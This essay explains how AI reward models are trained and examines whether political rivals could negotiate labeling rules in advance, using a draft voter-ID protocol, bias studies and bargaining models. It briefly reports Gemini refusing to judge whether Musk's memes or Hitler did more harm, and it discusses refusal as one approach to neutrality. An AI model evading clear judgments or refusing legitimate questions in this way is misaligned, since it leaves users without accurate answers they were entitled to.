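# Negotiated labeling protocols: can political rivals agree in advance on how AI reward models are trained?

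## Reward models, labels and political distrust

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Training changes the language model to raise the score, so the people who set up the scoring have considerable influence over what a chatbot tells its users about immigration or the death penalty. Those people currently work for the developer. Under a negotiated labeling protocol, political rivals would take over part of their job by agreeing on the scoring rules before anyone knew which answers the rules would favor. No publicly documented reward model has come out of such a negotiation, so the evidence on whether such a protocol could work is indirect. It comes mostly from environmental disputes, experiments in aligning AI with people who disagree with one another, and research on when people accept decisions that go against them.

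### From a label to a score

A language model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing. It can then answer a question in many different ways, but it has no particular tendency to give good answers. The classic remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model produces two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and a paid labeler picks the better one, following the developer's instructions. This choice is called a label, and the developer uses many thousands of labels to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r.

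The labels contain no numbers, only choices. A formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73, which means it predicts that 73 labelers in 100 will choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. Each label for A widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27, the probability the formula gave to B, and each label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73, the probability the formula gave to A. These changes cancel when 73 in 100 labelers choose A. For a single pair of answers, the gap therefore records only how the labelers split, and a pool of labelers that split the other way would have reversed it.

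The developer then uses the scores for reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but it leaves a lot of room. In the standard mathematical treatment, the ideal end point multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. Real training runs stop short of the ideal end point. Still, 27% of the labelers preferred B, and the finished chatbot would hardly ever give it. (Developers could combine labels differently, for instance by looking for maximum equal approval, the highest approval that opposed sides can share equally.)

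### Grading against written rules

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and a choice of A over B doesn't explain why the rater preferred A. Newer methods use a language model for much of the grading. The model receives the prompt, the answer and a rubric, which is a list of written criteria with points attached. For a question about the minimum wage, a rubric might give four points for stating the employment evidence accurately and three for presenting each side's best argument, and subtract three for volunteering an opinion. The total can be used directly as the reward, or the model's judgments can be used as labels to train a separate reward model.

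Some such written rules already address politics. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to reward its Claude models for answers that come close to a set of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

Both methods depend on human choices, but at different points. For comparisons, somebody selects the prompts, recruits the labelers, writes their instructions and decides what happens when two of them disagree. With a rubric, fewer people make the choices and each choice affects more scores. Whoever writes the line about volunteering an opinion settles in one sentence what thousands of labelers would otherwise have decided case by case. Somebody also has to pick the grading model, which may have its own leanings. Sakhawat,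 Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had language models classify news articles by political slant. The models often classified neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of the "Far Left" content and only 2.0% of the "Far Right" content. Classifying news articles is a different task from scoring chatbot answers, but a grader with similar errors could apply even a balanced rubric in an unbalanced way.

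### What users on both sides perceive

Users see the models' answers but not these choices. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how Americans perceive those answers. According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, the researchers put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. Respondents compared anonymized answers head to head and judged their slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or 18 each.

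Respondents perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, and this was true of both Democrats and Republicans. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and the slant Republicans perceived was stronger. Respondents perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least, with OpenAI's perceived slant four times Google's. They perceived the models of xAI, Elon Musk's company, as the second most slanted, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output.

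One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence. Respondents saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers presented both sides and used words like "complex" and "balance" more often. Respondents found these answers less biased and of higher quality.

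The study measures perceived slant, mostly on value questions, where no fact could show that an answer is slanted. It also can't show where the slant comes from. The sources could include the labels, the text that the models first learned from, and the standing instructions that companies add afterwards, so the study is not evidence against reward models in particular. But Democrats also perceived the slant, and they had no obvious motive to see one toward their own party, so it is difficult to dismiss the complaint as Republican imagination.

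A later round, on models released by late summer 2025, produced similar results. Hall (2025) reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats perceived a left slant in three of the five major models, and that xAI's Grok now ranked as the most left-slanted of all. Each party rated answers slanted its own way more favorably than the other party did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that opposed labelers could work from a common rule, though rating answers in a survey is very different from organized rivals agreeing on how to train a model.

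Hall thinks perceived neutrality should not be the only goal. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done society more harm, and Gemini's answer left the judgment to each individual. Google quickly fixed this. Rewarding a model for sounding balanced can still produce such answers, so a protocol would need a way to separate factual questions from value questions.

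### The federal government's rules

The US government has responded to the distrust mainly through its own purchasing. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). The order concerns federal purchasing, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) notes, and its text says that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market.

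Agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual prompts truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality bars a model from manipulating its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas", and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

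On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued detailed guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Under the guidance, every new federal contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, user resources, and a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask about training, or for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

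Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists the memorandum as in force. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

The OMB guidance probably does little to reduce the distrust. It sets no test of neutrality and no passing score. Its lists do not specifically mention labelers or their instructions, although a question about training could elicit that information. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The order's opening section also calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. People who support those programs are unlikely to accept the order's definition of neutrality as neutral, just as its supporters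 would not accept one that their opponents had written alone.

### The developers' own tests

The two best-known company tests of political bias date from autumn 2025, and both use a language model as the judge. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded five ways, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts drew more biased answers than charged conservative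 ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic instead tests pairs of requests. A model might have to argue for the Democratic position on health care in one prompt and the Republican position in the other, and a grader model checks whether both answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

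Hall's survey from about the same time as Grok's score found that Americans perceived Grok as the most left-slanted major model. Both results can be right, because a model may write equally good essays for two opposing sides and still lean one way when somebody asks it a question. A company can therefore pass a serious, well-designed test without addressing the public's complaint, because the company chose what to measure. Anthropic itself says that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

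The choice of judge raises a separate problem. Hall argues that a model with a slant from its training data may be unable to detect that slant, and reports that language models' ratings of bias often diverge from those of actual Americans. Anthropic checked its grader against others and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the grading is consistent, but it doesn't rule out a slant shared by both models, which is what a suspicious outsider would want to know about. The graders also applied the rubric differently in places. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

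Companies that test their own models for political bias also have a conflict of interest. Fortune (2025) describes complaints about bias as a high-profile business risk for AI companies under the new procurement rules, so a good score is worth money to the company that awards it. Hall compares the practice to students grading their own exams. The conflict doesn't show that the companies' scores are wrong, and Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can rerun its test. Outsiders, including the Washington Post in 2026, have also run their own tests.

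### Why full neutrality is out of reach

A better test would still need a definition of neutrality. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that true neutrality is unachievable under any definition. The midpoint between left and right is not neutral, because moderate views are political positions too, and declining to take a position tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Nor could anyone verify neutrality if it existed, because its consequences are uncertain and judging it by intent would require knowing what the developer meant. Training data and the people who supply feedback in RLHF also introduce biases, usually unintentionally. And since language models produce their answers partly at random, a model that was neutral on average could still be biased in a given conversation.

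The philosophical half of this argument depends on a demanding notion of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower kind may be achievable for people who already accept values such as tolerance. It requires only that a rule not be justified by claiming that one idea of the good life is superior. They also follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways of approximating it. For example, a model can refuse political questions, which treats everyone alike but may keep people from learning their rights. It can present all reasonable viewpoints, but somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable. It can also respond identically to every user or, in nearly the opposite approach, mirror each user's own politics.

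To test existing models, Fisher and colleagues had to choose the desired kind of answer for each type of question, and they call those choices subjective. For political opinion questions, they chose a range of viewpoints. GPT-4o gave that kind of answer 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and two human annotators who checked a small sample agreed with its grades 75% of the time. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, however, ordinary Americans judged OpenAI's models to be the most slanted.

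Somebody has to choose among the approximations of neutrality, and that choice is political. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" describing a model's leanings to users, but they leave open whether governments, companies, users or others should decide what goes on it. The same question of who decides applies to the rules behind a reward model. Rivals who wrote those rules together would only need to find the result acceptable, even if they disagreed about whether it was neutral.

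## What a negotiated labeling protocol is, and the argument for it

A labeling protocol is the full set of rules for producing the labels used to train a reward model. It covers how to choose the questions and labelers, what the labelers judge, how to settle disputes and how to combine the labels. The protocol is negotiated if representatives of opposed groups accept a final version before the labels and the trained model exist.

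The timing matters because, once a result is out, it is hard to tell an honest objection to the method from a complaint about the outcome. The American dispute over voter identification provides an example. *Elections* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and research for Congress, compared the change in turnout from 2008 to 2012 in Kansas and Tennessee, which had changed their ID requirements, with the change in four states that had not. Turnout fell by 1.9 to 2.2 percentage points more in Kansas and by 2.2 to 3.2 points more in Tennessee, and GAO attributed the difference to the ID laws.

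Officials from Kansas, Tennessee and Arkansas read excerpts of GAO's draft and objected to the choice of states. Opponents of ID laws cited the report as confirmation of their view, according to The Regulatory Review's *What are the Effects of State Voter Identification Laws?* (2014). The conservative Heritage Foundation, in *Revisiting the Lessons from the Voter ID Experience in Kansas*, complained that Maine, one of the comparison states, had a Senate race in 2012 and Kansas didn't. The objection looks fairly weak, because GAO had required any such races to be uncompetitive and got consistent results when it compared Kansas and Tennessee with individual states. If the same critics had accepted the four comparison states before GAO ran the numbers, they would have found the estimate much harder to reject.

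### A draft protocol for two questions

Suppose that one organization that favors voter ID laws and one that opposes them want to agree on how a developer trains a chatbot to answer two questions. The first is "Do voter ID laws lower turnout?" This is a factual question, because evidence could in principle settle it. The second, "Should voters have to show ID?", is a value question, because the answer depends on how much somebody cares about preventing fraud compared with making voting easy. A short protocol for both might read as follows:

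1. Range of questions: The protocol covers questions about laws that require people to show identification when they vote in person. Questions about what these laws do are factual. Questions about whether to have them are value questions.
2. Sides: One side favors requiring all voters to show government-issued photo ID, and the other side opposes it.
3. Labelers: For every answer, each organization supplies ten labelers from its own side.
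4. Labelers' question: For a factual question, "Does this answer follow rule 5?" For a value question, "Does this answer fairly include your side's perspective?"
5. Written rule, with an example: An answer to a factual question must report what the studies on an agreed list found, including any that found no effect. It must not extend a finding to places or years that the study didn't cover. For example, "ID laws lower turnout" breaks the rule if the only evidence comes from Kansas.
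6. Adjudication: A label on a factual answer stands if at least eight labelers on each side choose it. Otherwise one representative from each side must agree on a label and explain it in writing. If they can't, the developer discards the answer.
7. Combining the labels: A factual answer scores 1 if it follows rule 5 and 0 if it doesn't. For a value answer, take the share of labelers on each side who said yes. The lower share is the score.
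8. Freeze: Labeling starts only after both organizations have signed. From then on, they can change the protocol only under rule 10.
9. Audit: Both organizations may inspect every label and test the finished model.
10. Amendment: Both organizations must approve any change, and it applies only to later labels.

Value answers need no adjudication, because the disagreement between the sides is exactly what the formula uses.

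### What the rivals would fight over

The first dispute would probably be over which questions are factual and which are about values. Supporters of voter ID laws argue that the laws make people more confident in elections. This is a policy argument, but it contains a factual claim, and the MIT Election Data and Science Lab reports that research has found no consistent link between strict ID laws and voter confidence. Opponents would want the chatbot to mention this finding whenever it repeats the argument. Supporters could reply that, by the same standard, it should add a caveat whenever it repeats the opponents' claim that fraud at the polls is extremely rare. The studies that GAO reviewed identified few cases, but they relied on incomplete records.

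Defining the sides is also hard. In the survey of 3,554 adults behind Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans Continue to Back Expanded Early Voting, Voting by Mail* (2025), 83% favored requiring photo ID, including 95% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats. A smaller poll of registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026) found Democrats in favor by 72% to 22%. So the sides on this issue are very different from the parties. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoided this problem in a study of 20 other controversial issues by asking each participant one policy question per issue and sorting people by their answers. But somebody has to choose the question. For gun control, the researchers found three common survey wordings and picked the one they thought best captured the disagreement. For voter ID, the answers depend a lot on whether the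 question mentions how strict the law is. Under a strict law, a voter without ID casts a provisional ballot, which counts only if the voter takes further steps after Election Day. Under a non-strict law, the voter can sign a statement of identity and cast a regular ballot. Many people might favor one kind of law and oppose the other.

Supporters of photo ID could also ask why its opponents, at most 17% of Americans, should get an equal say. Stray and colleagues discuss a clustering method with a fixed number of sides, k, that guarantees representation to any like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population. Under this method, opponents of photo ID would be guaranteed representation only if there were at least six sides. Stray and colleagues still defend giving the sides equal weight, partly to protect minorities and partly to keep people on all sides using the same source of information.

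According to *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), labelers typically work alone and have no influence over their guidelines, which can be especially problematic for polarizing political topics. Organizations that chose their own labelers would have to decide between activists, ordinary sympathizers and people with relevant experience, such as poll workers or citizens without ID. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a paper on capturing labelers' differing views, recommends treating lived experience as a form of expertise. Each organization would also worry about infiltrators. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues reported their own positions and had little reason to lie, but a supporter of ID laws could pose as an opponent and approve answers that real opponents would reject.

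The wording of the labelers' question matters too. The one in rule 4 for value questions comes from Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. The later study by Stray and colleagues tried several alternatives, including agreement with "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". Some answers took the participant's own side, and others gave each side a short paragraph. Average approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answers, and agreement that the answer was fair was at most 2% lower. Asking about fairness apparently makes it easier for people to accept an answer that they would rather not hear, so an organization that wanted its labelers to hold out for its own view would prefer to ask about approval. (The difference may be less important than it sounds, because ratings on all the questions correlated strongly.)

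For the factual question, the fiercest argument would probably be about which studies to list. GAO reviewed ten earlier studies of ID requirements and turnout. Five found no statistically significant effect, four found a decrease and one found an increase. *Strict Voter Identification Laws, Turnout, and Election Outcomes* uses records from Florida and Michigan, which both allow people to vote without ID and keep track of those ballots. Ballots cast without ID made up at most 0.10% of the votes in Florida and 0.31% in Michigan, so a strict law could have blocked very few of the people who voted. This method can't count anyone who stayed home for lack of ID. Opponents of ID laws could therefore propose, on respectable scientific grounds, including only studies that compare turnout before and after a law with turnout in states that made no change. Supporters would immediately see that this criterion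 would include GAO's estimate and exclude the Florida and Michigan figures.

Even with the list settled, labelers would disagree about how to apply the rule. For *CIVICS* (2024), a dataset for examining the values in language models, three annotators agreed on a set of labels, labeled 699 value-laden prompts, and met to discuss 156 prompts on which they had disagreed. Afterward, all three gave exactly the same labels on 638 of the 699. Some of the disagreements came from working habits. One annotator might apply a label only if certain keywords appeared, while another applied every label that could be relevant. These annotators were collaborators with nothing to gain from a particular label. Political rivals would have something to gain, so the adjudicators in rule 6 would be powerful, and the organizations would fight over who the adjudicators were and what happened when they deadlocked.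 Even discarding the disputed answer would help whichever side prefers the model's untrained habits.

The date of the freeze would matter because an organization with its own AI staff could label a few thousand answers privately, train a small reward model and find out which rules favored it before signing. After the freeze, the amendment rule would let either organization veto a necessary update. In February 2026, for example, the House of Representatives voted 218 to 213 for the text of the SAVE America Act, which would require voters throughout the country to present a specified form of ID. If a law like this took effect, the older studies would be less relevant to the laws voters faced, but the side that liked the old list could refuse to change it.

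Audit rights would put both organizations in conflict with the developer. In *Project ideas*, a list of proposals for improving how people use AI to find out what is true, Finnveden notes that releasing the training data would give away something valuable, and that there is too much of it to check easily. A short set of written principles is easier to inspect, but outsiders may not believe that the developer used it. Finnveden suggests third-party auditors and protection for whistleblowers. He adds that groups with their own AI capabilities, potentially including opposition parties, could verify some claims by rerunning experiments or even entire training runs. Most advocacy groups could not do this today.

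### Labeling two answers

Suppose the chatbot answers the factual question: "Yes. Voter ID laws lower turnout by two to three percentage points." All ten supporters of ID laws judge that the answer breaks rule 5, but only six of the ten opponents do. The protocol requires eight, so the case goes to the two representatives. The answer applies GAO's estimates to ID laws in general, although GAO limited them to Kansas and Tennessee in 2012. It also omits the studies that found no effect. The answer scores 0. The opponents' representative might dislike this ruling but would struggle to write down a reason for a different one. An answer that gave GAO's figures for the two states and described the mixed results of the ten earlier studies could score 1, if the list contained nothing else.

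Suppose a model answers the value question this way: "Supporters say that an ID requirement deters fraud and makes people more confident in elections. Opponents say that fraud at the polls is extremely rare and that the requirement keeps some eligible citizens from voting. Most Americans favor requiring photo ID." Nine of ten supporters say that this fairly includes their perspective, but only six of ten opponents do, because the other four think the last sentence favors the supporters. The score is the lower share, 0.6. If seven of ten on each side would approve the answer without that sentence, the shorter version would score 0.7, and training would push the model to leave the sentence out.

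A simple average would have favored the longer answer instead, by 0.75 to 0.7, so the two organizations would have good reason to argue about the formula. Supporters would have a legitimate grievance about this one, since the model would learn to drop a true and arguably relevant sentence because four people disliked it.

### How the idea differs from similar ones

A developer who recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats as labelers would not get a balanced pool on voter ID. If Pew's figures hold, 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats would include about 83 people who favor photo ID, the same share as in the general public. With the approval rates in the example, the longer answer would win by about 0.85 to 0.70. Recruiting equal numbers of supporters and opponents of photo ID would solve this problem, but the developer would still write the instructions and choose the formula.

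A public vote on principles gives people outside the company some influence over those instructions. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write and vote on. But a vote doesn't need the losing side's consent, and somebody else still has to decide whether a popular principle such as "present balanced information" means the sentence about public opinion should stay. A bipartisan expert panel, such as the one the company Forum AI uses, can make that decision. Its members have political backgrounds but usually no mandate, so an advocacy group that dislikes a judgment can say that the expert never spoke for it. Under a negotiated protocol, the group would have signed the rule and chosen some of the labelers. The most similar practice outside AI is probably joint fact-finding, in which the parties to a dispute together frame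 the questions, choose the experts and methods, and review the results.

The freeze resembles preregistration in science, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect or examine the data. Both stop people from adjusting the method once they can see which choice gives the result they want. A negotiated protocol is much harder to produce, though, because rivals who expect opposite results must sign it. A research team can preregister a study without consulting its critics, who remain free to call the plan bad.

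Preregistration also usually leads to a fixed analysis of a fixed set of data, which anyone with the data can rerun to check whether the researchers kept to the plan. A protocol's labels are used to train a reward model, which then scores answers no labeler has seen and helps train a chatbot that will answer millions of differently worded questions. Both organizations could follow their protocol exactly and still get a chatbot neither expected. And while researchers often can't guess their results, rivals can already ask existing chatbots about voter ID and get a fair idea of which habits they want a protocol to reward or punish.

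### The argument in five premises

Finnveden gives the core of the argument for acting early, though for AI-based methods of investigation in general and not for reward models. On many controversial questions, nobody yet knows which side such methods will support, so it may be possible to persuade people now that a method is reliable. Once the answers are out, people who dislike them have an incentive to deny that the method was any good. Applied to labeling, the argument needs five premises:

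1. Rivals can agree on a protocol before they know the results. If they can't, there is nothing to train on, and the choice of rules stays with the developer or with whichever party controls government purchasing. Agreement reached after the results are out would lose most of its value, since each side would accept only the rules that had favored it.

2. The protocol settles most labels. If labelers keep splitting over what it means to "extend a finding", the adjudicators end up making the rules case by case, and they can see whom each ruling helps. If they deadlock instead, the developer discards the hard cases and trains the model mainly on questions that nobody was fighting about.

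3. It is possible to combine opposed labels into a reward that neither side dominates. Otherwise the larger or better organized side wins through the formula what it couldn't win in the negotiation. A formula can also fail both sides equally, by giving its best scores to answers so empty that nobody bothers to object.

4. The trained model follows that reward, and outsiders can check that it does. A model could give impeccable answers about voter ID at the polls and slanted ones about mail ballots, because no labels covered them. If the model did follow the reward but only the developer could confirm it, the rivals would be relying on the company's word, as they do now.

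5. People who were not at the table accept the answers, including unwelcome ones. If this is false, the protocol may satisfy a few dozen negotiators and leave public distrust where it was. An opponent of ID laws who reads that half of the ten earlier studies found no significant effect on turnout could conclude that the negotiators sold out. Finnveden expects people without technical knowledge to rely on track records and on endorsements from those they trust, so a lot depends on whether the organizations that sign still have their own members' confidence.

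The full argument needs all five premises. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all of them would hold only about a third of the time. They aren't independent, though, and the first two probably conflict. Almost anyone could sign a rule that requires the chatbot to be fair to both sides, but it would settle very few labels. A rule that names the acceptable studies of turnout would settle many more, which would also let both organizations work out who was going to lose.

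## Why rivals might agree on rules before they know the results

People who can't tell who will lose under a rule have less reason to fight over it. Political theorists have made versions of this argument that differ in what the people choosing the rule don't know.

John Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment about choosing the principles of a just society. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes the people behind the veil as knowing nothing about their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. They can't tailor a principle to their own advantage, so Rawls regarded whatever they would agree on as fair. He expected them to give priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose the highest overall return. So even people who don't know who they are might disagree about the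 rules, though not for selfish reasons.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had made a related argument in 1962 that doesn't require anyone to forget who they are. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available from Econlib, they consider a person deciding how many members of a group must agree before the group can act. If few must agree, the others can easily impose decisions that hurt this person. If nearly everyone must agree, that risk falls toward zero, but reaching a decision takes more time and effort because each member can hold out for a better deal. The sensible choice is the number that minimizes the total of the expected harm and the bargaining effort. People will estimate these differently, but Buchanan and Tullock think they can settle their differences by discussion, like players agreeing on the rules before a game, because none of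 them can predict whether they will be in the winning or the losing coalition on a particular issue.

Rawls stipulates that his people lack knowledge, whereas Buchanan and Tullock's people know exactly what they want and just can't predict how future decisions will turn out. They are self-interested, and they accept a general rule because they expect to win some decisions and lose others under it. This is much closer to the situation of an organization that opposes voter ID laws, which can't forget which side it is on. But such an organization may also fall under an exception. Buchanan and Tullock say that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society so sharply divided that people can predict the coalitions, if one coalition also starts with a clear advantage. They add that this exception shouldn't be given too much weight as long as people can move between groups.

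In the account by Finnveden, who credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the ideas, the uncertainty is instead about which side an AI-based method will contradict. He hopes that an early endorsement will have some lasting effect, because people who have publicly trusted a method may be more inclined to believe it later. One of his analogies is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress set up in the 1970s partly to rely less on budget figures from the executive branch. He suggests a similar non-partisan agency that would use AI to advise on policy. As evidence that the CBO works, he cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed, and none disagreed, that its forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals. The survey shows that economists trust the CBO, but not that politicians trust it when its forecasts hurt them.

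In a later essay for the research group Forethought, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden gives a slightly different reason. People may be more willing to invest in a strong new method while they expect it to support their current beliefs, and people who really hold those beliefs will expect this by default. On this account, both rivals sign because each is confident of winning, which matters considerably once the results arrive.

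### A bargain over an unknown lean

A small model can show why. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a chatbot both sides trust is worth b to each of them, and that the protocol turns out to lean by x. The left gets b + x, the right gets b − x, and both get 0 if they never reach an agreement. Let b be 1, and let x be equally likely to be +3 or −3. Before anyone knows x, the left expects

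½ × (1 + 3) + ½ × (1 − 3) = 1

and so does the right. Both are better off signing.

Then they find out x. The winner has 4 and the loser has −2. If the loser can leave without penalty and return to 0, it will. It stays only if the penalty for leaving is at least 2, whether in money, reputation or influence over later versions.

Rivals who expect this will take it into account before they sign. Suppose the penalty for leaving is 1. The loser leaves and ends up at −1. The winner ends up at 0, assuming a chatbot that one side has repudiated is worthless to the other. Signing is then worth −½ to each side on average, so neither signs. With no penalty, signing is worth 0, so a penalty too small to keep the loser in is worse than none. The model also weights gains and losses equally. If losses count double, even a binding agreement is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 4 = 0, and an advocacy group that has to explain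 a defeat to its members may well weigh losses more heavily than that.

Suppose each side is 80% sure that x will favor it. Each expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so both are more eager to sign than before. They would even welcome a heavy exit penalty, since each expects the other to want to leave. But the side that turns out to be wrong still ends up at −2, and because it was confident that an honest method would support it, it can conclude that the method was dishonest. Mutual optimism therefore makes a protocol easier to sign but harder to sustain. A mediator who noticed this optimism would do well to get strong exit penalties into the text while it lasted.

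If both sides expect the same lean, they may not sign. Suppose both see a 90% chance of a lean to the left. The left expects a payoff of 3.4 and the right expects −1.4, so the right refuses. With these payoffs, the right will sign only if it puts the chance of a left lean at two thirds or less. A shared expectation of a left lean is probably the most realistic case today, because Democrats and Republicans both perceive a left slant in most existing chatbots.

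But the right's refusal depends on what happens without an agreement. If existing chatbots already lean left by 2, the right currently gets −2, and −1.4 is an improvement. The left then has a reason to refuse a protocol that both sides expect to be neutral, because it would get only 1 instead of its current 2. The side that existing chatbots favor will accept a neutral protocol only if it values trust more than the lean it gives up. This is possible, since a slant that people notice and distrust may not be worth much to anyone.

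Two sides that are uncertain about the results can still disagree over the protocol, even when neither starts with an advantage. Any protocol with an expected lean between −1 and +1 is at least as good for both sides as no agreement, so each can hold out for its own end of that range. Buchanan and Tullock expect such holdouts when a decision needs everyone's consent, and they think the rewards then go to whoever is most stubborn.

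### Choosing principles for AI behind a veil

Psychologists and economists have put people behind a veil of ignorance in the laboratory, mostly to study how they would distribute money. The veil usually makes people give more priority to the worst-off, though some experiments found more support for maximizing the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to principles for an AI assistant. Across five online studies, 2,508 participants played a tree-harvesting game, each with three other players who were really bots. Some players' fields had many trees and others had few, and participants expected a bonus that rose with their harvest. An assistant would also harvest trees, and each participant chose the principle it would follow. It could help the most disadvantaged players, or it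 could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who already had good fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others learned it only afterward.

In the first study, with 239 people, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In two larger studies, with about 890 people each, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high, and these are probably better estimates of the effect. One small study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect. People may need a description of the principles before the veil changes which one they choose.

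After the game, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The important cases are participants whose first choice had helped them but would now hurt them. In the second study, among the these participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start.

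The gap seems to give some support to the idea that people stick to rules they chose in ignorance, but part of it probably comes from who was in each group. People who knew they had a poor field had a selfish reason to choose to help the disadvantaged, so it isn't surprising that most of them dropped the principle when they got a good field. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to a principle. Even so, a third of the veil group gave up their principle when it stopped favoring them. A two-sided protocol with a large lean always has a loser, so if organizations behaved like these participants, about a third of such protocols would collapse.

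The veil didn't make participants more likely to keep to the principle of maximizing the harvest after they received a poor field. Among those who had chosen that principle, only 29% of the veil group kept to it, against 33% of the others. Behind the veil, people who mentioned fairness when explaining their choice were more likely to stand by it. This suggests that negotiators of a labeling protocol should prefer a rule they could defend to their members as fair over one that only seemed likely to benefit them when they signed.

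Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the veil might help people with different political beliefs reach agreement. In their first study, political orientation explained at most 2.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. The fairness figure is hard to interpret because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and "it was fairer" may mean little more than "it helped the disadvantaged". The low figure for politics is less surprising given that the left and the right have no established positions on who should get help harvesting trees. Participants also chose alone, so the experiment didn't test whether opponents could negotiate a principle.

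### When the rivals can simulate the result

Participants in the tree game had no way to work out which field they would get, but political rivals could estimate x before signing anything. Either organization could give a language model the draft protocol and have it write a few hundred questions and answers about voter ID, play ten labelers from each side, and apply the scoring formula.

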